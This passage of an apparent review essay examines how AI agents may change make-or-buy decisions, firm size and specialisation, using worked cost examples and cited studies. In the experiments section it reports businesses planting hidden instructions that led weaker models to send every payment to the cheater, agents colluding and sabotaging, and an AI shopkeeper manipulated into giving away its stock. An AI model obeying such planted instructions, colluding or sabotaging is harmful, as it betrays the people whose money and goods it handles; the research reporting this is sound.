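The post's other argument applies even when nobody cheats. A human supplier's skills and character change slowly, so a buyer who has checked a supplier once can rely on the result for years. No one has yet shown that AI agents can keep the same goals and abilities over a long contract, so buyers may have to re-establish trust repeatedly. The post illustrates the potential cost with Bitcoin, which uses enormous amounts of electricity to verify every transaction afresh instead of relying on banks. If trust is cheaper to maintain inside a company, the post predicts that large companies will grow, alongside many one-person businesses in fields where long-term trust matters less.

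The volume-threshold model shows what the argument depends on. Let V be what the company spends each year on vetting its supplier, separately from the $100 it spends on each review. Because V is a fixed cost of buying, it offsets part of the fixed cost of doing the work in-house, and the threshold becomes (F − V) / (p + t − c). With the original figures, the results are:

| Vetting | Cost of one check | Yearly cost | Threshold |
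|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | $3,000 | $3,000 | about 143 |
| Every month | $3,000 | $36,000 | 60 |
| Every month, with cheaper checks | $500 | $6,000 | 135 |
| Every month, with much cheaper checks | $250 | $3,000 | about 143 |

If buyers have to check twelve times as often, outsourcing becomes less attractive unless the cost of each check falls to a twelfth or less. AI affects both the frequency and the cost of checks. A reliable check costs more when fraudsters use AI and less when buyers do.

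Two points weaken the conclusion that firms will bring work in-house. First, a company's own AI agents may be just as inconsistent as a supplier's. If an in-house agent needs the same monthly check, F rises by the same amount as V, and the threshold returns to 150. Second, an established payroll company keeps its legal identity, its reputation and the assets a court can seize when it changes its software. Fakes that are easy to make may therefore lead buyers to stay with known suppliers and avoid new ones, without moving any work in-house.

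### Who answers for the work

A company that buys AI output may still have to defend it to a court, a regulator or a customer. Hydari and Muzaffar separate the place where the work happens from the place where responsibility for it lies, which they call the accountability boundary. AI agents can move the work to a supplier while responsibility stays where it was. They name two conditions that decide whether both can move together:

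- Verification cost is the cost of finding out whether the output is correct, complete and defensible.
- Responsibility transferability is how far a warranty, certificate, insurance policy or professional rule can shift the duty to stand behind the output to somebody else.

When checking the work is cheap and responsibility for it can be transferred, they expect buyers to purchase the task as a separate component, as with extracting data from documents. If checking is expensive or responsibility cannot be transferred, as with audit sign-off, the party that answers for the result keeps control of the evidence, review and sign-off. Legal work can fall between the two, with outside tools used for drafting and a responsible lawyer controlling what goes to the court.

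AI agents make verification harder because the same request can lead an agent to call different tools and produce a different answer on each run. A buyer who has to defend the result therefore needs a record of the steps the agent took as well as its output. Agents can also make a company's rules harder to track. Approval limits used to be kept in software that had an owner, a test record and a history of changes. When an employee writes a limit into an agent's instructions, none of these may exist. Hydari and Muzaffar call the resulting clean-up work "rule debt", and the customer has to do it.

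This is often an argument against buying from a chain of AI agents, rather than against outsourcing in general. An outside party, such as a licensed professional or a full-service provider, may take responsibility and keep control. A company needs an outside auditor to sign an independent audit, even if its own staff could do the calculations cheaply. Payslips are easy to check, but if the tax office holds the employer liable no matter who made an error, the employer will want to keep the records and the final approval. It can still buy the calculation. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with worked examples from law, audit, procurement and other fields, but have not tested it on data.

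### Experiments with agents that buy and sell

Several experiments have let AI agents trade on behalf of people or simulated customers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to test how well agents find and choose suppliers. Some agents acted for customers who wanted a meal or a contractor's service, and others acted for the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase counted only if it included everything the customer had asked for, and the customer's gain was the value of the order minus the price. Agents shared some information, such as whether a contractor's crew had passed background checks, only in conversation with each other.

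When the search tool gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary text search, the leading companies' models still beat a simulated buyer who picked the cheapest business offering the right items without knowing its other features. The agents therefore did learn useful information by talking to each other.

But longer lists of suppliers made the choices worse. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses. They also tended to accept the first offer, which won between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third rarely won. A supplier in this market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its price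 or quality. The benefit that Shahidi and colleagues expect from search depends on agents comparing many offers, which these agents did not do.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat. Some advertised invented awards and reviews, and others hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business. The fraud that Noahpinion fears worked against weaker models, and a buyer could largely avoid it by paying for a better one. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are much more capable, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

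Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents' bargaining over real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each told Claude what they would sell and buy, and their agents then traded for a week without asking anyone to approve the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which it randomly gave each person an agent using either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus agents sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. People with the weaker agent did not notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated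 theirs. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

A similar gap in business services could cancel the saving on transaction costs. A buyer whose agent is weaker than the supplier's might pay 12% more, which is $60 on a $500 contract review, while halving the transaction cost would save only $50. Used goods and legal services are very different, but the example shows that the price an agent negotiates can matter as much as the cost of the negotiation. Project Deal also provides little evidence about opportunism, because the traders were colleagues who handed over the goods in person.

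In the follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices sent agents to exchange books. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because they knew too little about what people wanted. Employers face the same problem with suppliers, since cheaper negotiation does not help a company that has not explained what it needs. Coase counted the difficulty of explaining needs among the reasons for hiring staff.

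Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that AI agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool with a defined input and output, but struggle when they must deal with each other as lasting partners with separate goals. Its experiments also produced collusion and sabotage. These findings suggest that agents are better suited to outsourcing well-defined tasks than to contracts that the parties have to adapt over several years. Agents that sell can also be manipulated. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

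The experiment closest to outsourcing is *Diagon*, by Liu, Shang and Jin (2026). In it, 25 agents running on five inexpensive models hired each other for work from a pool of 234 tasks, including document editing, data analysis and writing code. Each agent had one speciality. An agent hiring for a task received sealed bids and chose a winner by price, proposal and past conduct. It guaranteed the contractor half of the bid, then inspected the work and decided how much of the other half to pay. It could not see the task's official score, so it had to judge the quality itself, as a client does. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

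The agents completed useful work at a profit, and without instructions some came to specialise in assigning tasks and others in doing them. Pairs of agents also hired each other repeatedly, much as firms keep a trusted supplier. But disagreements over payment persisted. The market's rules left payment to the buyer's judgement, and agents withheld money. Williamson's theory predicts this kind of behaviour when one side can exploit a gap in the contract. Changes to the rules also had side effects elsewhere in the market.

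The profits partly reflect the design, because Liu and colleagues set the reward for each task at five times what a standard model would spend on it, and higher for difficult tasks. The market also required agents to outsource every task. The experiment therefore shows that agents can run an outsourcing market, but not whether they would choose to outsource. Diagon's software lets researchers allow agents to do their own tasks, so a further experiment could give the same 25 agents the make-or-buy decision.

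## Do firms still need specialist suppliers when AI supplies the expertise?

In the contract-review example, much of the $60,000 yearly fixed cost pays for somebody to learn an area of law and keep up with its changes. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics who has long studied how firms organise costly knowledge, now thinks AI could remove one of the main reasons for buying such knowledge from specialists.

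### Why expertise belongs where people use it most

Until recently, specialised knowledge existed only in the heads of experts with limited time. In *AI research and policy*, a summary of his own work, Garicano describes organisations as a way to make the most of that time. In his model from 2000, workers deal with common problems and pass the unusual ones to an expert, an arrangement known as management by exception. Because workers filter out the easy cases, the expert can spend the whole day on problems that need expensive knowledge.

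Training someone in a branch of tax law costs the same whether they apply it once or a thousand times, so the cost per use falls the more they use it. A company with a few tax questions a year would rarely use an in-house expert's knowledge, while an adviser with many clients uses it every day. According to the knowledge-based theory of the firm, knowledge that is expensive to acquire therefore belongs with whoever uses it most often. For most companies and most kinds of expertise, that is a specialist supplier.

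A book extract on ProMarket cites Charles Babbage's related point from 1833 that when workers specialise, an employer can buy just the amount of each kind of labour the product requires. A company with 20 tax questions a year needs about 2% of the time of an expert who answers 1,000. The company can easily buy those 20 answers, whereas it would struggle to hire an expert for 2% of their time.

In a 2009 paper, Garicano and the economist Thomas Hubbard tested the theory using US Census data on law firms. They found that firms in larger markets covered fewer fields of law. This fits the theory, because a lawyer with more potential clients nearby can fill the week with one kind of case. But the finding is more about how lawyers divide work among themselves than about when a client would stop hiring them.

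Specialisation has also long been increasing. Soumaya Keynes cites evidence of this in *Will AI End Centuries of Specialisation?* (2026), a *Financial Times* column that the newspaper *Al Bayan* published in Arabic. Researchers using British court records found that the watchmaker's trade of 1550 had split into dozens of occupations 200 years later, including watch engravers, gilders and spring makers. Specialisation rose as markets grew. Another study scored Swedish occupations from 1880 to 2019 on how far each came from the division of labour. Strongly specialised occupations accounted for about 60% of employment between 1990 and 2019.

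### What happens when the knowledge becomes cheap

Suppose that keeping up with one branch of tax law costs $50,000 a year. A company that uses the knowledge 20 times a year pays $2,500 per use. A specialist who uses it 1,000 times pays $50. If the specialist charges only what the knowledge costs, buying saves the company $2,450 each time, far more than the trouble of dealing with an outsider. Now suppose that AI makes the knowledge cheaper for both of them:

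| Yearly cost of the knowledge | Company's cost per use | Specialist's cost per use | Difference | Uses a year at which the company should do it itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $50 | $2,450 | about 333 |
| $20,000 | $1,000 | $20 | $980 | about 167 |
| $5,000 | $250 | $5 | $245 | about 48 |
| $2,000 | $100 | $2 | $98 | about 20 |

The last column shows the volume threshold again, with knowledge as the only fixed cost. It assumes a transaction cost of $100 per purchase, as in the contract example. Once the knowledge costs $2,000, the company saves $98 on each question by buying the answer but spends $100 on finding, briefing and checking the specialist, so it should answer its own questions.

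The specialist is still 50 times cheaper in the last row, but the company cares about the dollar saving, which is only $98 on a $100 cost. The specialist's own use of AI doesn't restore its advantage in knowledge, because the table already applies the lower price to both sides.

However, the company in the example should keep buying until AI makes the knowledge about 96% cheaper, at roughly $2,040 a year. If the knowledge is only 90% cheaper, the company should still buy, because the difference of $245 is more than twice the transaction cost. For a company with only five questions a year, the knowledge has to fall to about $500 a year.

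Garicano applied the theory to AI in *The Vanishing Advantage of Specialization: AI, Knowledge Utilization, and the Boundary of the Firm*, presented in September 2026 at a conference for Brookings' economics journal (Brookings 2026). The numbers above are illustrative and do not come from his paper. That month, Keynes reported Garicano's view that the historical trend could reverse if AI makes complex specialisms easy for anyone to use. Firms would then find it easier and cheaper to do the work themselves than to coordinate with outside experts. Garicano said that such a reversal would make AI unlike every earlier technological advance.

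Keynes gives the example of an economics columnist who builds her own website instead of hiring a freelance engineer. She needs only one website, so she can't spread the time she spends learning over many uses. If learning to build it takes a month, she should hire the engineer. If an AI model reduces the work to two days, and finding and briefing a freelancer takes one day and costs $1,500, she may well do it herself. She rents the engineer's knowledge from an AI vendor instead of acquiring it. AI also removes the difficulty Babbage noticed, because she can buy expertise by the question.

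To show that people already do work outside their own occupation, Keynes cites OpenAI data in which about 17% of work-related messages concern tasks from other occupations. This is weak evidence about outsourcing, because a marketing manager who asks ChatGPT to write code may be replacing a freelancer, a colleague in the IT department, or nobody. Work moves into the firm only when the manager replaces a freelancer.

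### Who solves the hard problems?

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to a version of Garicano's model. People in the model have equal time but different amounts of knowledge. They do work such as drafting contracts or answering customers, and run into problems of varying difficulty. A person can solve a problem only if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty. Otherwise they can ask someone else, which takes some of the helper's time. Some people work alone. Others form firms in which the less knowledgeable become "workers", who do the routine work, and the more knowledgeable become "solvers", who help with problems the workers can't solve.

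The size of these firms depends on how often workers need help. Suppose that each worker faces 40 problems a month, that helping with one takes an hour, and that a solver has 160 hours a month. If workers can solve 50% of the problems themselves, each asks 20 questions a month and one solver can support eight workers. If they can solve 75%, a solver can support 16, and if they can solve 90%, 40.

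AI enters the model as a technology that turns computing power into agents, all with the same level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can do the work themselves or advise people. Non-autonomous agents can only advise, because of technical limits or regulation. The results depend on this difference and on how much the agents know:

| Kind of AI | What people do differently | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
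| Autonomous, with the knowledge of a worker ("basic") | The best solvers turn to supporting AI's work, and the most knowledgeable workers become solvers | The most knowledgeable gain and the least knowledgeable lose |
| Autonomous, with the knowledge of a solver ("advanced") | The least knowledgeable ask AI for help, and the least knowledgeable solvers go back to routine work | Both the most and the least knowledgeable |
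| Non-autonomous | People take problems to AI but still do all the work themselves | Mainly the least knowledgeable |

Basic autonomous AI makes firms smaller, according to the 2024 abstract of Ide and Talamàs's *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. The arithmetic above shows one reason. When the most knowledgeable workers become solvers, those who remain in routine work know less on average and ask for help more often, so each solver can support fewer of them. Advanced autonomous AI moves some solvers back to routine work. They need help less often, so by the same arithmetic each remaining solver can support a larger team.

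Non-autonomous AI, which can only give advice, helps the least knowledgeable people most because it gives them answers without competing for their work. It is also cheaper to use as an adviser than autonomous AI, since its computing power cannot be used for routine work instead. The most knowledgeable people do worse than with autonomous AI, because non-autonomous AI competes with them as an adviser and cannot do routine work for them. Total output is also lower, so a rule that limits AI to giving advice would reduce both inequality and output.

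These results are about teams, so applying them to outsourcing takes some interpretation. The model puts people who help each other in the same firm, but in practice a solver can be a senior colleague or an outside lawyer. If the solver is an outside lawyer and the workers are the client's staff, non-autonomous AI favours less outsourcing, because a clerk with a good AI adviser can handle problems that used to go to the lawyer. Advanced autonomous AI similarly reduces the number of questions the clerk takes to the lawyer. Basic autonomous AI could favour more outsourcing, since the best lawyers can use it to do routine work at low cost and sell far more of it. But those lawyers then have less time for ordinary questions, so the client has to take these to someone who knows less.

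Some evidence supports parts of this picture. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), Garicano's slides on the paper, cites a study of 5,179 customer support agents in which an AI assistant helped the least experienced most. This fits the prediction for non-autonomous AI, since the assistant gave advice and people still did the work. The slides also cite payroll and vacancy data showing that entry-level jobs in exposed occupations, such as junior programming, fell sharply after 2022 while older workers gained. That is closer to the prediction for basic autonomous AI. Ide and Talamàs mention a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on mergers and acquisitions said AI had taken over routine document review and freed junior lawyers for legal analysis and client work. None of this evidence shows whether a client's own staff took work from an outside adviser.

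The model also assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. In a separate paper that Garicano summarises, people's time keeps its value if computing power is scarce or AI can only advise. Once computing power is abundant and AI works autonomously, the paper finds that opportunities to use AI become the limit and the least skilled people are displaced. If firms lack such opportunities, a specialist with many clients may have an advantage, because it has more work on which to use the same AI.

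### Suppliers use AI too

Using AI doesn't restore the specialist's advantage in knowledge, but it may help the specialist work faster. At a yearly cost of $2,000, the company in the example is almost indifferent, since buying saves $98 and costs $100. If a specialist who has handled 1,000 similar cases needs only two minutes less for each question than the company's own staff, at $75 an hour, the saving grows by $2.50 and the company should buy. A gap of half an hour would add $37.50. The gap might be smaller than that, however, because a good AI adviser helps inexperienced staff most.

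A stronger reply is that AI is costly to keep useful in fast-changing fields, where a firm that does its own work has to keep rewriting its tools and procedures. *The Headless Firm* predicts that specialists in these fields will spread this cost over their clients. The paper draws on research by the economist Benjamin Jones, who showed that as knowledge grows, people have to specialise more narrowly to reach its frontier. The paper also predicts that specialist AI agents will take on much of this narrow work, so the supplier may be a small firm that sells one agent.

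In the tax example, suppose that AI makes the law itself free to learn, but each rule change costs $500 because someone has to test whether the AI system handles the new rule and correct its instructions. With one change a year, that is $25 per question for the company with 20 questions and $0.50 for the specialist. The $24.50 difference is less than the $100 transaction cost, so the company should do the work itself. With 12 changes a year, the difference is $294 and the company should buy. Buying becomes cheaper above about four changes a year. A company could therefore bring a stable field in-house and keep buying advice in a fast-moving one, even if it has equally many questions in both.

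The company may be able to spread some costs over many subjects, as a specialist spreads them over many clients. Ide and Talamàs note that the general-purpose models companies now use can do many kinds of task with little extra training. Suppose that connecting an AI system to the company's records and managing access to it costs $10,000 a year. If the company uses the system only for its 20 tax questions, this adds $500 to the cost of each. If it uses the system for 1,000 questions a year in tax, employment law, insurance and other fields, this adds only $10 to each, which is no more than a specialist with 1,000 tax questions would pay.

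A company can spread the cost of connecting an AI system to its records across every subject it uses the system for, but testing whether the system applies a new tax rule correctly helps only with tax. The AI vendor could do that testing for all its customers, but the company would then depend on the vendor instead of the specialist.

*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) makes a related argument that AI moves complexity around instead of removing it. In one of its examples, an adviser at the bank Morgan Stanley receives a meeting summary, a draft follow-up email and updated client records about forty seconds after talking to a client. According to the paper, a firm can benefit from such a system only if it fits the system into its existing work and has people whose expertise complements it. Both are fixed costs that a company with 20 questions a year would find hard to recover.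 A large bank has enough client meetings to recover them, so it can build the capability itself.

### Checking, reputation and liability

The utilisation example leaves out the work of checking AI's answers. *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?* (Jarrahi, 2026) points out that AI has made answers, analyses and code easy to produce, but has not made it easier for experts to understand and verify them. If the company therefore has to spend $15,000 a year keeping a reviewer's knowledge of tax law up to date, the cost is $750 per use, compared with $15 for the specialist. The $735 difference is again far larger than the transaction cost.

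Herzog (2026), in *AI and the reshuffling of labor*, describes a castle garden in Normandy that had made its own German version of its leaflet. When Herzog and her companions said at the ticket counter that they came from Germany, the young woman there asked them to check the leaflet because it still needed correcting. A professional translator would have sold the garden both the text and the confidence that it was right. The garden could easily ask visitors to check the text for free, because German tourists visit every day and a mistake does little harm. A company that prepares its own tax return has no similar source of free checks.

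People without expertise may not realize that AI's answers need checking. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, quotes the economist David Autor's warning that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence". A company that drops an adviser can have the same illusion, because a wrong answer often looks just like a correct one. If it underestimates its errors, it will bring too much work in-house, and it may reverse the move after an expensive error.

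The cost of checking AI's work depends on the task. In the accounting comparison described earlier, a model got every exercise right on all 20 attempts, so a company might reasonably check only a sample of such work. A disputed point of tax law has no agreed answer to check against. *A Model of the Babbage Firm* offers a way to think about this difference by distinguishing specialists, who reason a question through on the spot, from generalists, who look for existing knowledge, fill in the gaps and sometimes make mistakes. In the model, who should handle a question depends on how each processes information, not on their skill or the question's complexity. The best division of work can leave specialists' questions scattered among those of generalists. If in-house staff with AI resemble these generalists, a company might answer most questions in a field itself and still buy answers to individual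 ones, with no clear level of difficulty separating the two.

Some clients pay specialists for assurance as well as expertise. George (2026), in *The Scarcity Theory of Specialization*, separates three functions of specialisation: it spares any one person from having to know everything, it coordinates people, and it certifies that knowledge is sound. George argues that AI removes the need only for the first. He writes about scholars, but the distinction also applies to companies. A bank that is about to lend money may want an opinion from a known law firm, even if the borrower's own staff could write the same text with AI. The law firm has a reputation to lose and can be sued if the opinion is negligent, so its opinion gives the bank an assurance that the borrower cannot provide itself.

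Reputation and insurance also favour large suppliers, which can spread the cost of building a good name over many clients. But these advantages matter only where somebody outside the company relies on the work. For an internal question, such as whether a travel expense is deductible, the company bears most of the cost of a mistake and can decide that the risk is worth taking. Companies could therefore answer the many small questions themselves and use advisers only for the few formal opinions.

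These arguments cover what clients may still need from specialists, but not what they will pay. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) warn in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* against assuming that AI will lower the price of legal help. If they are right, clients whose in-house costs have fallen may leave even a specialist with a real advantage.

### Who trains the next specialists?

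Many experts learned their trade at specialist suppliers, where juniors do routine work for clients and learn from seniors. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, firms now hire fewer juniors because AI handles this routine work, so fewer people will develop senior judgement. Garicano's slides cite research in which companies that adopted AI reduced junior employment mainly by hiring more slowly, while promoting more of their existing staff.

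Garicano and the economist Luis Rayo model apprenticeship as an exchange in which juniors do menial work in return for training. AI reduces the value of that work. Whether training survives depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio, the value a trained expert produces with AI divided by the value AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), apprenticeships remain at least as profitable as they were before AI. Suppose AI alone does work worth $100,000 a year. If an expert with AI produces $300,000, the ratio is 3 and training is safe. If the expert produces $250,000, the ratio is 2.5, so training becomes shorter, and further progress in AI could end it.

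A collapse of training would affect companies that do the work in-house as well as those that outsource it. A company that brings legal work in-house often relies on lawyers trained at a law firm, and would find fewer of them to hire. Experienced reviewers would become more expensive, and the logic of utilisation is that scarce knowledge should go where it is used most. In ten or twenty years, suppliers could therefore win back some of the work that needs judgement, even if clients take over much of it now. If AI became good enough to replace that judgement too, the shortage of experts would matter much less.

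### Which assumptions decide

Both sides accept that a specialist spreads a fixed cost over more uses. They disagree about how much of this cost AI removes. Let f be the yearly fixed cost of expertise that remains, including upkeep and checking, let m be the client's uses and M the specialist's. The client should buy if

f(1/m − 1/M) + a > t

where t is the transaction cost and a is any other advantage of the specialist on each use, such as faster work, fewer errors or a signature that a bank will accept. With M at 1,000 and a at zero, the left-hand side is:

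| Fixed cost that remains | 2 uses a year | 20 uses a year | 400 uses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250 | $25 | $1 |
| $2,000 | $998 | $98 | $3 |
| $17,000 (AI costs $2,000, a reviewer $15,000) | $8,483 | $833 | $26 |

With a transaction cost of $100, the company with 400 uses should do the work itself and the company with two uses should buy, in every row. The argument about fixed costs changes the answer only for the company in the middle. A large move in-house would therefore require AI to do most of the checking as well as the work, or many companies to have enough questions to employ their own reviewer.

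The table leaves out the possibility that AI also makes it cheaper to buy from suppliers. If agents cut the transaction cost from $100 to $20, the company with 20 uses should buy even when only $500 of fixed cost remains. The market for patents offers a precedent. *Specialization in a Knowledge Economy* found that American firms came to produce in fewer industries, while small firms specialised in innovation and large ones in production. Its model attributes 20% of the fall in the number of industries per firm, and slightly more than all of the split between innovation and production, to patents becoming easier to trade and better protected. Evidence from the pro-patent reforms of the 1980s supports a causal link. Those changes made it cheaper to buy knowledge from other firms. AI does that too, but it also makes it cheaper to do without a specialist, so the patent evidence covers only one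 of these two effects.

The two sides also differ in the size of *a*. It is close to zero for a routine question when the company can check the answer and nobody else relies on it. For an opinion that a lender requires, *a* can be thousands of dollars, and the company will buy the opinion even if the knowledge behind it costs nothing.

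## Does AI favour larger firms with more central control?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart set out the property-rights theory of the firm in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. The theory defines a firm as a set of assets, such as machines, client lists and software, that have one owner. The know-how in a supplier's or an employee's head was never such an asset, because it left with the person. AI could turn some of it into records and software that a company can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that this will lead to larger firms with more central control.

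### Who can walk away with what

The theory starts from the premise that contracts are incomplete, meaning they cannot specify what happens in every situation. When a situation is not covered, the owner of an asset decides how to use it. Ownership therefore determines what each side would keep if they stopped working together, which affects how much each can demand while they continue. A supplier that expects to bargain from a weak position later will invest less now.

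Suppose a payroll company could spend $45,000 building a tool for one client, and the tool would be worth $80,000 to the two of them together. They cannot describe the tool precisely enough in advance for a court to judge whether the company built it properly, so they have to bargain over the $80,000 after the company has spent the $45,000. Assume each side gets what it could earn by walking away, plus half of what they gain by staying together.

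If the tool is worth nothing elsewhere, the payroll company gets $40,000. It would lose $5,000, so it does not build the tool. Now suppose it owns the tool and could earn $30,000 by using it for other clients. Its share becomes 30,000 + (80,000 − 30,000)/2, or $55,000, and it builds the tool.

| Owner of the tool | Value if the two sides part | Supplier's share | Supplier's gain after spending $45,000 |
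|---|---|---|---|
| Either side | $0 | $40,000 | −$5,000 |
| Supplier | $30,000 | $55,000 | $10,000 |
| Client | $30,000 | $25,000 | −$20,000 |

The client could pay the $45,000 in advance, but the supplier could then build something poor without a court being able to tell.

Owning the tool protects one side but weakens the other. If the tool works only after the client has spent months tidying its records, the client has to invest too, and it receives just $25,000 when the supplier owns the tool. Under property-rights theory, the side whose investment matters more should therefore own it. Bringing the work in-house does not end hold-up. An employee who thinks of a better tool cannot take it to another employer, and so has less reason to develop it. Williamson treated in-house work mainly as a remedy for hold-up, whereas in property-rights theory it changes who is vulnerable. A later section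 describes a well-known test from trucking, where a driver may own the truck or drive the company's.

### How AI could move control to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are responding to Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 he argued against economists who thought a planning board could run an economy, on the grounds that much of the necessary knowledge is local. A shopkeeper knows which truck will return half empty, or where to find spare stock when supplies fail, and no central office could gather all such facts in time. The same problem limits how much a firm's head office can usefully decide.

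Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the example of a café chain, which I simplify here to a headquarters and two cafés, each with a manager. A manager can put effort into learning the neighbourhood's tastes, but no contract can specify that effort. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one, as in a franchise. In the model, headquarters and the two managers each receive a share of the proceeds equal to what they would add by joining the others, averaged over all possible orders in which the three could join one at a time.

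Let v be what a manager's extra effort adds when she works with headquarters and only her own café. Two further numbers matter:

- λ is the factor by which her effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. If it is 1.5, the same effort adds 50% more.
- α is the share of v that she could obtain without headquarters, using a café that she owns.

In half of the possible orders, the manager arrives before headquarters. Her effort then earns her αv if she owns the café and nothing if she does not. In one order out of six, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and her effort adds v if the managers own the cafés and λv if headquarters does. In the remaining orders she arrives last, and ownership makes no difference. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 exceeds 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

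λ > 1 + 3α

Owning the cafés never reduces headquarters' reason to invest, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If α is 0.2, the condition holds when coordination makes a manager's effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

In Hayek's world the condition fails, because the second café's ovens are useless to headquarters without the second manager's knowledge. Until that manager joins, owning both cafés is worth no more than owning one, so λ is effectively 1. Central ownership then only takes away the first manager's fallback, so each manager should own their café.

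AI can change this by turning local knowledge into something that headquarters can own. Software can digitise paper records, learn skilled workers' habits from transcripts of their work, and find patterns that local staff had not noticed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that Walmart's head office can now learn from sales data that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, which once only the local shopkeeper would have known. Once the knowledge can be transferred along with the café, headquarters can own both, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

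Headquarters also has to make use of what it knows. If it owns N cafés but can process information from only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 50 cafés, with α still at 0.2, the results are:

| Cafés that headquarters can process | Coordination gain needed (λ) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 |
| 25 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1.2 |

If joint direction doubles the value of a manager's effort, the condition holds once headquarters can process at least 31 of the 50 cafés. AI raises K because a model can take in hundreds of pages of records at once and look up others as needed.

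Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. A franchised café is a separate firm, so a chain that buys it brings the café's work in-house. Similarly, a repair company might hire independent technicians because they know its customers' machines. If AI records what the technicians know, the company can own that knowledge and employ its own staff.

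However, the model does not determine which firm becomes the centre. A payroll company with 1,000 clients could record how each client's clerks handle unusual cases and then run all the payrolls together. Control would move to the centre, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, but to a specialist supplier, and its clients would outsource more.

### What could keep control local

AI can also spread knowledge outwards to local owners. A café owner with a good AI model may be able to plan purchasing and advertising as well as a head office does, which raises α, the value she can create alone. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the coordination gain needed for central ownership rises from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can make local ownership newly workable, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other. Researchers have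 yet to measure whether AI raises λ or α more.

Knowledge in a file is also easier to copy or steal than knowledge in a person's head. Chatterji and colleagues point out that what an AI model has learned is stored in its weights and can easily be transferred to other machines. They add that firms have avoided some contracts with outsiders for fear of giving away their intellectual property. As a question for research, they raise the possibility that advanced AI could uncover competitors' secrets anyway, in which case keeping work in-house would no longer protect a firm's secrets and firms would have one less reason to avoid outsourcing.

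Central ownership can also reduce the supply of local knowledge. A manager who knows that headquarters will record everything she learns has less reason to learn it, much like the supplier in the last row of the payroll table. The chain can rely on its existing records for years if local tastes change slowly, but it still needs somebody to keep learning about the neighbourhood if they change quickly.

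Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name further limits. AI may handle rare cases badly because it has seen few examples of them. Some work needs a person who can see and touch the situation, and some decisions must be made faster than a distant computer can reply. Laws may require a human to decide, or customers may prefer one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though they acknowledge that local control could do better during a turbulent transition.

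### Could AI agents remove the limit on firm size?

Coase thought that managing costs stop firms from growing without end. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model how AI might change this limit. They separate competence, meaning skill at tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, the ability to work well with others. In their illustrative economy, output per worker rises at first as a growing firm divides its work more finely, then falls as its members lose more time and information to each other. The size at which output per worker peaks is

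1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

where y is the average coordination score of the firm's members. Competence does not appear in the formula. It raises output at every size but leaves the best size unchanged.

| Coordination score | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (most people in the example) | 6 |
| 0.90 | about 17 |
| 0.97 (the best human coordinators) | about 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Copies of one AI model could in principle pass the threshold of 1, because they can share their complete working notes and have no separate careers to protect. Imas and colleagues describe a path on which firms shrink at first, because a manager with competent agents needs fewer people. Once agents coordinate well enough, one giant firm takes over any sufficiently large market. Further gains in competence then shrink that firm, since fewer agents can supply everyone. The scores are invented for illustration,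 and the paper does not forecast when or whether AI will cross the threshold.

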